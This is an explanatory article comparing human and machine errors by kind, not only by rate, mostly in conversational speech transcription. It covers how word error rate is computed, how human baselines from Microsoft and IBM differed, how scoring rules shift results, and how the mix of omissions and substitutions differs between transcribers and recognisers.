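# Human and AI errors compared by kind as well as by rate

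## What does an equal error rate leave out?

AI researchers usually call a system "human-level" when it makes about as many errors as people do on the same test. Such a claim needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on that test. Human parity is the claim that the system's error rate is no higher than the baseline's. In a well-known example from speech recognition, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system at Microsoft had slightly outperformed professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls, with an error rate of 5.8% against 5.9% on one set of calls. These rates measure only how many mistakes each side made, so they would be the same if the professionals had mostly left words out and the machine had mostly written wrong ones.

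A human baseline depends on who the people are and the conditions they work under. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving people the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the system. They recommend a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which would set a very different baseline from professional transcribers. Conditions alone can change whether people or models do better. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same questions about images to people and 20 AI models. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds, 13 of the models beat them, but only 6 did when people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Kang and colleagues also reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of this type and found that 52 had no human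 baseline.

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores human judges give a system's translations and the scores they give human translations. Both the system and the human translators can still make errors under this definition, and the result holds only for the test used. Parity is also easier to reach on a small test, because few differences are statistically significant.

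Every "human-level" claim, whether about transcription, translation, image recognition or reasoning, compares a system's total errors with those of some group of people. Each total combines different kinds of mistakes, so readers have reason to ask which kinds it includes.

### How a transcript gets its score

Transcription is a convenient place to start, because the scoring method already sorts errors by kind before it adds them up. An evaluator begins with a reference transcript, the carefully checked text against which every other transcript of the recording is scored. A program lines up the new transcript with the reference and looks for the smallest number of edits that reconciles the two. A substitution is a wrong word in place of a spoken one; when a person does it, it is a mishearing. An omission is a spoken word missing from the transcript (the speech literature calls it a deletion,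 hence the D below). An insertion is a word in the transcript that matches no spoken word. The word error rate, or WER, is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, omissions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference.

The program finds the smallest number of edits by working up from short stretches of text, a procedure that von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, set out in full. Let d(i, j) be the fewest edits that reconcile the first i words of the reference with the first j words of the transcript. Then

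d(i, j) = the smallest of: d(i−1, j) + 1; d(i, j−1) + 1; d(i−1, j−1) + c

The first option leaves a reference word unmatched, which is an omission. The second leaves a transcript word unmatched, which is an insertion. The third pairs the two words, with c = 0 if they are the same and c = 1 if they differ. The starting values are d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. The value for the two complete texts is the numerator of the WER formula, and tracing back the choices that produced it gives S, D and I.

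The same total number of errors can sometimes be divided into kinds in more than one way, as von Neumann and colleagues point out. Suppose a speaker says "yes please" and the transcript reads "please do". A scoring program can pair the words in order and report two substitutions, or it can match the two instances of "please" and report an omission and an insertion. The total is two errors either way. Some scoring tools break such ties by giving substitutions a slightly lower weight, so anyone who compares the kinds of error in two transcripts should run both through the same tool.

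Counting errors by the word has other odd effects. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) found that a recogniser had written "some of us" for "summer's". Standard scoring counts this one misheard word as three errors, one substitution and two insertions, which would be a WER of 300% if the word stood alone. Harrington and colleagues counted it as one error. Writing "going to" for "gonna" also counts as two errors, unless the evaluator standardises the spellings first.

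Now take a reference of exactly 20 words and three transcripts of it.

| | Text | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | so I told him that we could meet on Friday if the weather was good and he said yes please | |
| A | so told him we could meet on Friday if the weather was good and he said yes please | 2 omissions |
| B | so I told him that we can meet on Thursday if the weather was good and he said yes please | 2 substitutions |
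| C | so I told him that we could not meet on Friday if the weather was not good and he said yes please | 2 insertions |

Each transcript has two errors in 20 words, a WER of 10%. A reader of A will probably stumble at "so told him" but supply the missing "I", and the missing "that" is harmless and unnoticeable. In B, "can" for "could" hardly matters, but "Thursday" would lead somebody to go out on the wrong day, and nothing else in the transcript would make a reader suspect the error. In C, the two negations partly cancel, since a plan to meet in good weather suggests no meeting in bad weather. The main sign of trouble is that "yes please" no longer answers an offer. Deleting the second "not" would lower the WER to 5% but make the transcript a worse record of what the speaker said, because the sentence would then rule out a meeting in good weather.

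Errors like "Thursday" are common in practice. Harrington and colleagues examined by hand 1,341 errors that one recogniser made on the speech of thirteen young British men. They judged that 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning, and that 26.5% lost it while still making sense in context and sounding like what the speaker had said. Those judgements are partly subjective and concern a single system. Still, the researchers' own experience suggests that such errors are easy to miss. They made their reference transcript by correcting the recogniser's output, and despite their training in phonetics they missed several errors in the first rounds of checking.

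Omissions are not always as harmless as those in transcript A, either. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eleven recognisers for dictation, gives the example of a dictated message with eleven sentences of about equal length. A recogniser that gets every eleventh word wrong has a WER of about 9%, and so does one that drops a single sentence and transcribes the other ten perfectly. Scattered wrong words give a reader some chance of noticing a problem, but a message with a missing sentence may still read smoothly.

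Hallucinations fit the three categories badly. A hallucination is a fluent phrase or sentence with no basis in the audio. It is essentially a long insertion, but the alignment may not count it as one. If a speaker says "he said yes please" and a recogniser writes "thank you for watching", the alignment pairs the words one to one and counts four substitutions. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) accepts a definition of hallucination as output with no connection to the reference in sound or meaning, but adds that such connections are hard to estimate. A low WER does not rule out hallucinations. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of recogniser output in which human annotators marked the hallucinations, has examples in utterances with a WER of only 6.25%.

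### Four things that can match

The error rate is therefore only the first thing on which people and a machine might agree. The second is the error composition, the share of each kind of error in the total. For the recogniser that Harrington and colleagues studied, it was 59% substitutions, about 37% omissions and about 4% insertions. The third is the set of items (clips, images or questions, depending on the test) on which the errors fall. The fourth is the wrong answer itself. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two image classifiers with nearly equal accuracy, one of which labels bears as cats and the other as books. Most people would find the first mistake easier to understand, but a reader given only the error rates and the lists of failed images could not distinguish the two systems.

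A small invented test shows how loosely the rate of errors is connected to their kind. The test has fifty words, split into ten clips of five. A person and four machines all get the word "fifteen" in clip 1 wrong.

| | Error rate | Composition | Clips with errors | "fifteen" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 of 50 (4%) | 1 substitution, 1 omission | 1, 2 | "fifty" |
| Machine W | 2 of 50 (4%) | 2 substitutions | 1, 7 | "sixteen" |
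| Machine X | 4 of 50 (8%) | 2 substitutions, 2 omissions | 1, 7, 8, 9 | "sixteen" |
| Machine Y | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 substitutions | 1, 2 | "sixteen" |
| Machine Z | 6 of 50 (12%) | 6 substitutions | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | "fifty" |

Machine W matches the person only in error rate. Machine X makes twice as many errors but splits them half and half, as the person does. Machine Y makes errors on exactly the same clips as the person, but more than twice as many. Machine Z is the least accurate and has trouble with five clips that the person finds easy, but on the one clip where both fail, it writes the same wrong word as the person. Someone who compared only error rates would conclude that W is the human-like machine.

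Error rates partly constrain how many failures two parties share. Two parties who each fail 10 images out of 100 may share all ten failures or none, but if each fails 60, they must share at least 20. Some overlap also arises by chance, and a fair measure has to subtract it. Once that is done, accuracy and the choice of items can still vary separately. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that accuracy fixes only a model's average score, whereas its match with people depends on whether the items that are hard for people are also hard for the model. The image model SigLIP was more accurate than people in that study, but its successes followed human difficulty less closely (a correlation of 0.53) than those of Claude Opus 4.6 did (0.81).

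Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that human participants with similar accuracy may also make much the same errors or entirely different ones. They warn that a machine and a person can look well aligned on an easy test simply because neither makes enough errors for differences to show.

### Consequence is a separate question

A machine could match people on all four counts and still make serious mistakes, if people's mistakes are serious too. The harm an error does depends on the words involved and how the transcript is used. Von Neumann and colleagues contrast a missing filler word, such as "um", with a missing negation. Leaving out "um" does no harm in the minutes of a meeting, though it would be an error in a strictly verbatim record.

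The WER formula gives every error the same weight, so it can be badly misleading. *WER is Unaware* (2025), a study of conversations with patients, compares a transcript with a WER of about 12%, whose errors had a significant clinical impact, with one with a WER of 33%, whose errors had none. All 26 automatic measures tested ranked the first transcript above the second. One selected pair shows that this can happen, but not how often. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*. They compared several measures with people's judgements of English transcripts and found that WER matched those judgements least.

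Weighting errors by severity helps account for their consequences, but the total can still hide what kinds of error went into it. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, Ding (2026) compared five commercial systems with 26 people, both professional interpreters and advanced students, on simultaneous interpreting from English into Chinese. Two expert raters, one of them Ding, marked each error as major or minor and counted five minor errors as one major. On one part of a prepared speech, the best system scored 7.0, close to the eight strongest people, whose scores ranged from 4.0 to 7.6 and averaged 6.0.

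The errors behind those scores were very different. The system made four major errors of meaning or logic and nine minor shifts of meaning, while the eight people averaged 1.2 and 2.4. It had no minor omissions and dropped no items from lists, while the people averaged 5.9 minor omissions and 4.5 dropped list items. In an unscripted interview, the three best systems averaged 15.0 and the four people nearest to them averaged 14.6, and again the systems distorted more and the people omitted more. The groups were small and each system interpreted each text only once, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the difference was in the same direction in both texts, and it matters to a listener because the people more often left out part of what the speaker said, while the systems more often replaced it with something else.

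## How was the human error rate in transcription measured?

The 5.9% human error rate that Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2016 came from one vendor's routine work. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues reported that IBM had commissioned more careful transcripts of the same calls, and that the best of them had an error rate of 5.1%. IBM's recogniser had a lower error rate than Microsoft's (5.5% against 5.8%), but only Microsoft's had reached human parity by its own team's measurement, because the two teams had measured different people working in different ways.

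The calls come from an evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in 2000. The test has two halves of roughly 21,000 words each: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. CallHome is harder for both people and machines to transcribe. On that half, Microsoft measured error rates of 11.3% for its transcription vendor and 11.0% for its recogniser, while IBM measured 6.8% for its best transcriber and 10.3% for its recogniser. IBM's best transcriber made about 40% fewer errors than Microsoft's vendor.

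### Older estimates

Before 2016, researchers usually put the human error rate on Switchboard at about 4%, and *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) still used that number as its baseline. The figure comes from Lippmann (1997), a review of human and machine speech recognition. Court reporters and temporary employees had transcribed the calls, and linguists and speech scientists then checked more than 14,000 words of the transcripts. The checkers listened repeatedly to both sides of each call, examined the waveform and voted on difficult passages. They found an average error rate of 4%, but Lippmann's only source is a personal communication, so readers cannot look up which calls the checkers used or how much the transcribers differed. This uncertainty hardly mattered in 1997, when a good recogniser had an error rate of 43% on Switchboard, but it is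 very important when a recogniser is within a point of the human figure.

The Linguistic Data Consortium, a University of Pennsylvania group that produces speech and text data for research, has documented its figures better. *What is Quality?* (Cieri, 2006) describes how the Consortium carefully transcribed 36 telephone calls, transcribed them again, and compared the two versions. They differed by 4.1% or 4.5%, depending on which was used as the reference. Careful transcription, by two independent annotators and a lead annotator who settled their disagreements, took more than 30 hours of work per hour of audio. Transcripts from a commercial firm and from the Consortium's own quick method differed from the careful ones by 6.2% to 6.6%.

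Glenn, Strassel and colleagues (2010) later confirmed in *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency* that careful methods produce more agreement than quick ones. Other researchers usually cite their figure of 9.6% for quick transcription. Xiong and colleagues noticed that their recogniser at Microsoft ended up with a lower error rate than its training data, because most of that data consisted of quick transcripts.

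The Consortium's figures are rates of disagreement between two transcripts, which is slightly different from a rate of error. If two transcribers each get a share e of the words wrong, and seldom make mistakes on the same word, their transcripts will differ on about 2e of the words. A disagreement of 4.1% to 4.5% would then mean that each careful transcriber was wrong on about 2%. However, some disagreements have no right answer. Consortium staff sorted 552 discrepancies from six of the calls into transcriber errors, judgement calls and insignificant differences. Many of the discrepancies that affected the score involved hesitations or broken-off words, which a careful listener could reasonably write down in more than one way. Leaving out word fragments and filled pauses such as "um" lowered the disagreement rate by 1.5 points, or about a third.

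### The Microsoft and IBM procedures

Microsoft used a large commercial vendor that transcribed dozens of hours of its speech data every week. One transcriber worked from scratch, and a second person listened to the audio and corrected the result. One week the researchers added the NIST calls to the work-list without comment. The transcribers heard the same clips as the recogniser, which were short sentences or fragments from one side of the call. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), by two members of the Microsoft team, explains that this made the work easier because the voices were separate, but harder because the transcriber could not follow the exchange between the speakers. The researchers wanted to measure ordinary, high-volume professional work rather than the best that people can do.

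IBM's vendor, Appen, knew about the experiment and took an active part in it. It assigned four native speakers of US English who had done well on earlier projects, and familiarised them with the Consortium's transcription guidelines, including those on contractions, partial words and spelled-out abbreviations. Three transcribed all the calls independently, listening to the audio three or four times and spending 12 to 14 hours on each hour of it. The fourth, a senior transcriber, then checked each transcript, which took about two more hours per hour of audio. The researchers removed punctuation and markers for noises such as laughter, scored the three transcripts against the reference, and used the lowest of the three error rates as the human error rate.

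| | Switchboard (%) | CallHome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1, 5.6 | 8.7, 7.8 |
| IBM transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3, 5.1 | 6.9, 6.8 |
| IBM transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7, 5.2 | 8.0, 7.6 |
| IBM recogniser | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft recogniser | 5.8 | 11.0 |

Choosing the best transcriber by their result on the test itself favours people. If three transcribers are equally good, their error rates on any particular set of calls will still differ a little by luck, and the lowest will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations below the rate they share, assuming a normal distribution. A researcher who reports only the lowest rate counts that luck as skill. Luck probably played a small part here, because transcriber 2 had the lowest rate on both halves of the test, before and after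 checking. But in that case 5.1% is the error rate of the best of three hand-picked professionals, and a typical professional would do worse.

On Switchboard, this choice can determine whether people or IBM's recogniser come out ahead. The three checked transcripts have an average error rate of 5.3%, only just better than the recogniser's, and the recogniser beat transcriber 1. On CallHome the choice doesn't affect the result, since even the worst unchecked transcript, with an error rate of 8.7%, was clearly better than the recogniser's.

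Selection and checking also explain less than half of the gap between the two human figures on CallHome. Even before checking, IBM's weakest transcript was 2.6 points better than the one from Microsoft's vendor, which had gone through a second pass. Stolcke and Droppo learned from the IBM team that its transcribers had access to the entire conversation, and they suggest that this could account for the difference. Friends and relatives mention people and events without explaining them, and a transcriber who has heard the rest of the call is more likely to recognise a name or get used to a speaker's pronunciation. The briefing may have helped too, because the reference transcripts followed the same guidelines, so IBM's transcribers were less likely to be marked wrong for how they wrote something they had heard correctly. Saon and colleagues point to a much lower rate of omissions in their best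 transcript, which could result from any of these conditions or from the extra time.

Nobody varied any condition on its own except the final check, so it is unknown how much each of the others contributed. The extra effort made much less difference on Switchboard, where Microsoft's 5.9% is within the range of error rates for IBM's three unchecked transcripts.

Saon and colleagues also objected to the Switchboard result because 36 of the 40 speakers in that half of the test appear in the recordings used to train recognisers, so a machine can learn their voices in advance. Stolcke and Droppo checked this with the four remaining speakers. Their recogniser had an average error rate of 7.5% on those four, against 5.9% on the familiar speakers. The human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same difference (7.7% against 6.0%), so the four were apparently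 just harder to understand. Four speakers is a very small sample, but the result gives little support to the idea that familiar voices produced the appearance of parity.

### What the scoring rules change

Before a program counts errors, it normalises the transcripts by applying rules that remove irrelevant differences of spelling and format. Some of these rules affect people and machines differently. NIST's rules treat hesitations as optional, so leaving them out doesn't count as an error, and Microsoft deleted them all from its recogniser's output because they could only add errors. The team also adjusted the rules by trial and error until they had removed systematic differences between the human transcripts and the reference. Stolcke and Droppo admit that this was effectively "cheating" on behalf of the human transcribers.

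Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, rescored the same Microsoft transcripts using rules that they published. The human error rate was 7.0% on Switchboard and 14.0% on CallHome, and the recogniser's was 6.9% and 12.9%. They could not reproduce the earlier rates because the Microsoft team had not described its cleaning process in detail. One likely difference they identified is that they count a contraction such as "I'm" as one word, while the earlier scoring counted two. This shortens the CallHome reference from about 21,600 words to 20,200, which alone would raise a rate of 11.3% to about 12.1% for the same number of errors.

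The recogniser's lead on CallHome thus grew from 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points, though neither transcript had changed. Stolcke and Droppo had found no significant difference between people and the recogniser on any of three statistical tests. Mansfield and colleagues found none on two of those tests, but they found a significant difference in the recogniser's favour on the third, which compares the number of errors in each utterance.

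Errors in the reference transcript can matter even more. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a linguist to correct the Switchboard reference. They found that most of the corrections were needed because a script had automatically expanded every contraction, whatever the speaker had said. They tested six recognisers, including a later IBM system, which had an error rate of 4.63% with the original reference and scoring rules. Newer NIST rules lowered this to 4.39%, the corrected reference to 2.72%, and further rule changes to 2.30%. Half of the errors originally counted against the system disappeared, although its output stayed the same. The 0.1-point lead of 2016 is very small compared with that change.

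Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts from commercial services and scored them with the corrected reference. The two best had error rates of 4.33% and 4.84%, and the team concluded that IBM's system was superhuman. The comparison somewhat favoured IBM's system, which received the calls already cut into utterances at the right places, while the human services received whole recordings. But the same help lowered the other five recognisers' error rates by at most 1.3 points, so it probably does not explain a two-point lead by itself. The linguist who corrected the reference could consult the human transcripts but not the machine ones, which may have lowered the human error rates slightly.

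One of the services, TranscribeMe, sold verbatim transcripts at $2.75 a minute, which had the 4.33% error rate, and "first drafts" at $0.79 a minute, which had an error rate of 12.95%. Part of the difference comes from how the drafts were scored. They did not label the speakers, so the researchers had to compare them with a reference that merged both sides of the call, sometimes wrongly where people talked at once. The more expensive transcripts were presumably also more accurate.

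### A comparison from 2026

Researchers today can get a human figure by having part of a sample transcribed twice, as the Consortium did. Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center did this to check the quality of some 700,000 machine-transcribed recordings in *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026). People transcribed 600 clips, about nine hours of audio, and other people independently transcribed 100 of them. The two human versions differed by 2.57%. The machine transcripts, made with OpenAI's Whisper large-v3-turbo, differed from the human ones by 5.14%.

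The machine's transcripts differed from people's on 5.14% of words, exactly twice the 2.57% on which people differed from each other. Bestvater and colleagues call this gap of about two and a half words in a hundred modest, and write that the machine approaches the agreement between people. The ratio of the underlying errors, however, is probably larger than two. By the reasoning used above for the Consortium's figures, a disagreement of 2.57% suggests that each person was wrong on about 1.3% of the words. The 5.14% includes the machine's errors and those of the person whose transcript served as the reference, so subtracting 1.3 leaves about 3.9% for the machine, or three times the human rate. This calculation assumes that errors seldom coincide, that the 100 clips were as difficult as the rest, and that every disagreement has a right answer, none of which is certain.

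Error rates also depend on the audio. The machine's rate was 3.87% on sermons and services but 7.55% on programmes with callers, so a corpus with more phone-ins would have produced a worse result. Human transcripts vary with the material too. The Consortium's careful transcripts of broadcast news differed from each other by only 1.3%, or 0.9% under newer scoring rules, far less than its transcripts of telephone calls. Pew's 2.57% is therefore a reasonable human figure for religious radio under Pew's procedure, but it would be far too strict for family phone calls.

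### How much effort should count as human?

A recogniser with an error rate of 9% on CallHome would have a rate well below Microsoft's human figure of 11.3% and well above IBM's 6.8%, so its developers could cite a published measurement to call it either "superhuman" or "not yet human-level". Which human figure is the better comparison depends on its purpose. A company that wants to know whether a machine can replace its transcription vendor should compare it with the vendor's ordinary work, including the effects of haste and missing context. Someone who wants to know whether machines can understand speech as well as people should compare them with people who had a fair chance to understand it. Microsoft's transcribers did not quite have that chance, because they heard isolated clips.

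The second question has no obvious stopping point, though. Stolcke and Droppo point out that IBM could have hired more transcribers or let them confer about passages they disagreed on. Lippmann describes an experiment with sentences read aloud from business news in which individual listeners had an error rate of 1.9%. Combining three listeners' answers by majority vote reduced the rate to 0.5%. Lippmann used the lower figure for the comparison with machines, considering it more representative of what highly motivated listeners can achieve. The error rate also depends on who the listeners are. In another experiment that Lippmann reviews, native speakers had an error rate of 2.6% on newspaper sentences, and non-native speakers had a rate of 7.4%.

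At some point, the agreement that transcribers gain through more effort also stops reflecting how well they hear. They can agree more closely on a mumble by adopting a rule for how to write it, but as Stolcke and Droppo note, this would not mean that they had understood the speaker any better. Cieri proposed transcribing the clear speech fully, marking the unclear parts and leaving those out of the scoring.

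The 2016 parity result compared the combined output of several recognisers with the work of one transcriber and one checker. Microsoft's system reached its 5.8% error rate by weighing up the recognisers' alternatives and merging them. Individually, the recognisers had error rates of 6.4% to 7.7% on Switchboard and 12.2% to 17.0% on CallHome, so none of them matched the human transcripts on either half of the test.

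## Do professional transcribers and speech recognisers make different kinds of errors?

Two teams examined the same transcripts from Microsoft's 2016 comparison and came to different conclusions. Stolcke and Droppo judged the recogniser's errors "surprisingly similar" to those of the vendor's professional transcribers. Mansfield and colleagues found that people left out significantly more words and that the recogniser wrote significantly more wrong ones. The conclusions differ because the teams looked at different properties of the errors. The breakdown of errors that Xiong and colleagues published with the original result helps to reconcile the two findings. The figures below are percentages of the words in the reference transcript.

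| | Substitutions | Omissions | Insertions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, people | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| Switchboard, recogniser | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| CallHome, people | 4.1 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 11.3 |
| CallHome, recogniser | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 11.1 |

On CallHome, omissions made up about 58% of the human errors but only about 30% of the recogniser's. The recogniser's substitution rate was 2.4 points higher than people's and its insertion rate 0.7 points higher, but its omission rate was 3.2 points lower, so the differences almost cancel. Smaller differences also cancel on Switchboard. Human parity on these calls therefore meant similar total error rates with rather different mixes of errors. Xiong and colleagues noticed that people omitted more, but still described the two sets of errors as substantially the same, with one exception.

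### Where the errors looked alike

Stolcke and Droppo first checked whether people and the recogniser had trouble with the same speakers. The two halves of the test, Switchboard and CallHome, each contain 40 conversation sides, a side being one end of a telephone call. The human and machine error rates for each side had a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, where 1 would mean the two rates rose and fell exactly together. Two people on CallHome had extreme machine error rates, of 37.5% and 64.7%. Each was a second person at one end of the line, and the recogniser processed each side as if it had only one speaker. Without these two, the CallHome correlation was 0.80.

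Something about the speech, such as the speaker, subject or line quality, evidently made some calls hard for both people and the machine. But the two could still have made different kinds of errors on those calls. If a person omitted every mumbled word and a machine replaced each one with a wrong word, their error rates would be perfectly correlated across speakers.

Stolcke and Droppo also listed the ten most common substitutions, omissions and insertions for people and for the recogniser, and the lists overlap a great deal. Of the ten words that people omitted most often on CallHome, eight are also on the recogniser's list, including "I", "it", "and" and "the". On Switchboard, seven of the ten are on both lists. People and the recogniser both often wrote "is" for "was" and confused "a" with "the".

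The exception was the recogniser's most common substitution, which was to write an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" where the speaker had only hesitated with "uh" or "um". It did this 45 times on CallHome and 29 times on Switchboard, while the human transcribers did it 5 and 4 times. The sounds are similar, but speakers use "uh" to make the other person wait and "uh-huh" to encourage them to go on. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that people are keenly aware of this difference, and that the recogniser lacked a model of the dialogue that might have helped it. Xiong and colleagues' explanation is that the human transcribers of the training data labelled the two sounds inconsistently. The confusion added only about 0.2 points to the error rate.

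Stolcke and Droppo ran a guessing game at a speech-processing conference in 2017. Visitors saw the reference transcript of one utterance next to the human and machine versions, with the errors highlighted, and guessed which version was human. They were right in 188 of 353 trials (53%), which is not significantly better than chance. Some correct answers were easy because they involved human misspellings or the "uh-huh" confusion, which the researchers had pointed out to the players.

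The game was a weak test of whether the kinds of error differ, because a difference in proportions is hard to see one utterance at a time. If only one of the two versions contained an error, a player who attributed omissions to people and all other errors to the machine would be right about 64% of the time on CallHome and 57% on Switchboard, given the mix of errors above. The players' result is compatible with a true success rate between about 48% and 58%. They probably did not use this rule, since most would have had no reason to think of it.

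### Where the errors differed

Mansfield and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the counts of each kind of error utterance by utterance. For omissions, the test takes the difference between the human and machine counts for each utterance, ranks the differences by size, and adds up the ranks, treating them as positive where one transcript had more omissions and negative where the other did. If people and the machine tended to omit equally often, the sum would be close to zero.

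The recogniser omitted significantly fewer words than people on both halves of the test, 31% fewer on Switchboard and 49% fewer on CallHome, but it made significantly more substitutions on both (p < 0.0001 in each case). It also made significantly more insertions than people on CallHome, though not on Switchboard.

The team then used a program, which was 96.4% accurate on test data, to sort the words into three classes. Function words, such as "the" and "of", mark grammatical structure. Content words, such as nouns and most verbs, carry most of the meaning. Conversational words include hesitations, acknowledgements and cues such as "well".

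- **Function words** accounted for the most errors, simply because they are so common, but had the lowest error rate for their frequency. The recogniser omitted 23% fewer of them than people did on Switchboard and 40% fewer on CallHome.
- **Content words** showed large differences on CallHome, where the recogniser was 80% more likely than people to mishear them and about three times as likely to insert them.
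- **Conversational words** had the highest error rate for their frequency. People missed 8% of them on Switchboard and over 13% on CallHome. The recogniser missed 65% fewer but misheard 81% more.

These results are compatible with the overlapping top-ten lists, because common words will top almost any list of errors. In *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors*, Zayats, Tran and colleagues (2019) compared two human transcripts of about 1.3 million words of Switchboard, one a careful correction of the other. For most words, the number of times transcribers missed the word was roughly proportional to how often speakers used it. Someone who skipped words at random would produce a list headed by "I", "and" and "the", much like the lists for the professionals and the recogniser.

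The lists also cover only some of the errors. On CallHome, the ten most common substitutions account for about 8% of all substitutions, for both people and the recogniser. The ten most common omissions account for about a third of all omissions, and they differ in number in a way that isn't apparent from the words alone. People omitted their ten most commonly omitted words 444 times in total, while the recogniser omitted its ten 248 times.

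Hesitation sounds are another case in which one category, substitution, covers different mistakes. Mansfield, first author of the 2021 paper, studied them more closely in a University of Washington doctoral dissertation, *ASR and Human Recognition Errors* (Mansfield, 2021), which counts "uh" and "um" as different words. The professionals confused these two 129 times and the recogniser 38 times. The recogniser wrote an acknowledgement in place of a sound such as "hm" 72 times, and people did so 6 times. Swapping "uh" for "um" hardly changes the conversation, but a false "uh-huh" can make a speaker appear to agree.

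### Expected and unexpected words

Mansfield and colleagues also measured whether people and the recogniser tend to replace what was said with something more predictable. They used surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context:

H(w) = −log₂ p(w | the preceding words)

Here p is the probability that a language model gives to the word. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. For a run of n words, the researchers took the average:

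H(w₁ … wₙ) = −(1/n) × the sum of log₂ p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ)

They then subtracted the surprisal of the transcript's wording from that of the reference:

ΔH = H(reference) − H(transcript)

A positive ΔH means the transcriber wrote something more predictable than what the speaker said. In Mansfield's dissertation, each run includes the first correct word after the error, so there is something to compare even when the transcript has a gap. Suppose the speaker says a word with probability 1/64, the transcript has a word with probability 1/16 instead, and the next word has probability 1/4 in both. The average is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 bits for the speaker's words and (4 + 2)/2 = 3 bits for the transcript, so ΔH is 1 bit.

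For substitutions, the average ΔH was 0.38 bits for the recogniser and 0.23 for people. A ΔH of 0.38 bits means that the recogniser's wording was typically about 1.3 times as probable, per word, as the speaker's. The dissertation gives almost the same figure for the recogniser (0.39) but −0.05 for people, so the human figure apparently depends on details of the analysis. In both versions, the recogniser's substitutions were more predictable than people's.

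This measure is somewhat circular. The language model that calculated the probabilities had learned from telephone calls that Microsoft also used to train its recogniser, so the two would tend to assign high probabilities to the same wording. People can also draw on knowledge of the world that neither model has. Mansfield's examples suggest how this knowledge affects errors. When a speaker described a teacher who had cut off his thumb, the recogniser wrote that "he calls his son", which is ordinary English but completely wrong. It also wrote "french" for "flinch". A human transcriber wrote "sound" for "town", so that a band had "a college sound", a mistake that fits the subject.

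The recogniser had particular trouble with rare words. It misheard 299 words that were outside the measuring model's vocabulary, compared with 110 for people. This helps to explain its extra insertions. For example, when a speaker said "jazzercise", the recogniser wrote "jazz exercise", which counts as one substitution and one insertion. The machine transcripts contained 189 such combinations, compared with 80 in the human ones. The counts of insertions on their own were much closer, at 239 for the machine and 209 for people. Most of the machine's additional insertions therefore came from mishearing something the speaker had said.

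### Do people always omit more?

*English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Thomas, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite pattern of omissions in broadcast news. It compared an IBM recogniser with careful human transcripts of two sets of recordings. The transcribers followed much the same procedure as in IBM's earlier telephone study, and the researchers again used the best of three checked transcripts.

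| | Substitutions (%) | Omissions (%) | Insertions (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set DEV04F, best transcriber | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Set DEV04F, recogniser | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Set RT04, best transcriber | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Set RT04, recogniser | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 5.9 |

The recogniser omitted about three times as many words as the best transcriber. It made more errors overall, and omissions were also a larger share of them (34% and 37%, against 22% and 21% for people). Many of the missing words were short. On RT04 the recogniser dropped "and" 92 times and "the" 69 times, while the transcriber dropped each 21 times. Thomas and colleagues suggest that speakers do not fully pronounce these words, but that people can infer them from grammar and meaning. The most common human insertion was a hesitation sound, and removing all hesitations from the human transcripts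 lowered their error rate by 0.1 points.

The type of speech could explain the reversal, because news presenters speak more clearly than people on the telephone and their sentences are closer to written English. The careful procedure could also explain it. The telephone calls can help separate these explanations, because Microsoft and IBM both had people transcribe them. Saon and colleagues published top-ten lists for IBM's best transcriber and recogniser, like those from Microsoft. The following totals are the sums of the counts in each list of omissions.

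| Omissions of the ten most-omitted words | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor | 223 | 444 |
| Microsoft recogniser | 167 | 248 |
| IBM's best transcriber | 134 | 135 |
| IBM recogniser | 160 | 290 |

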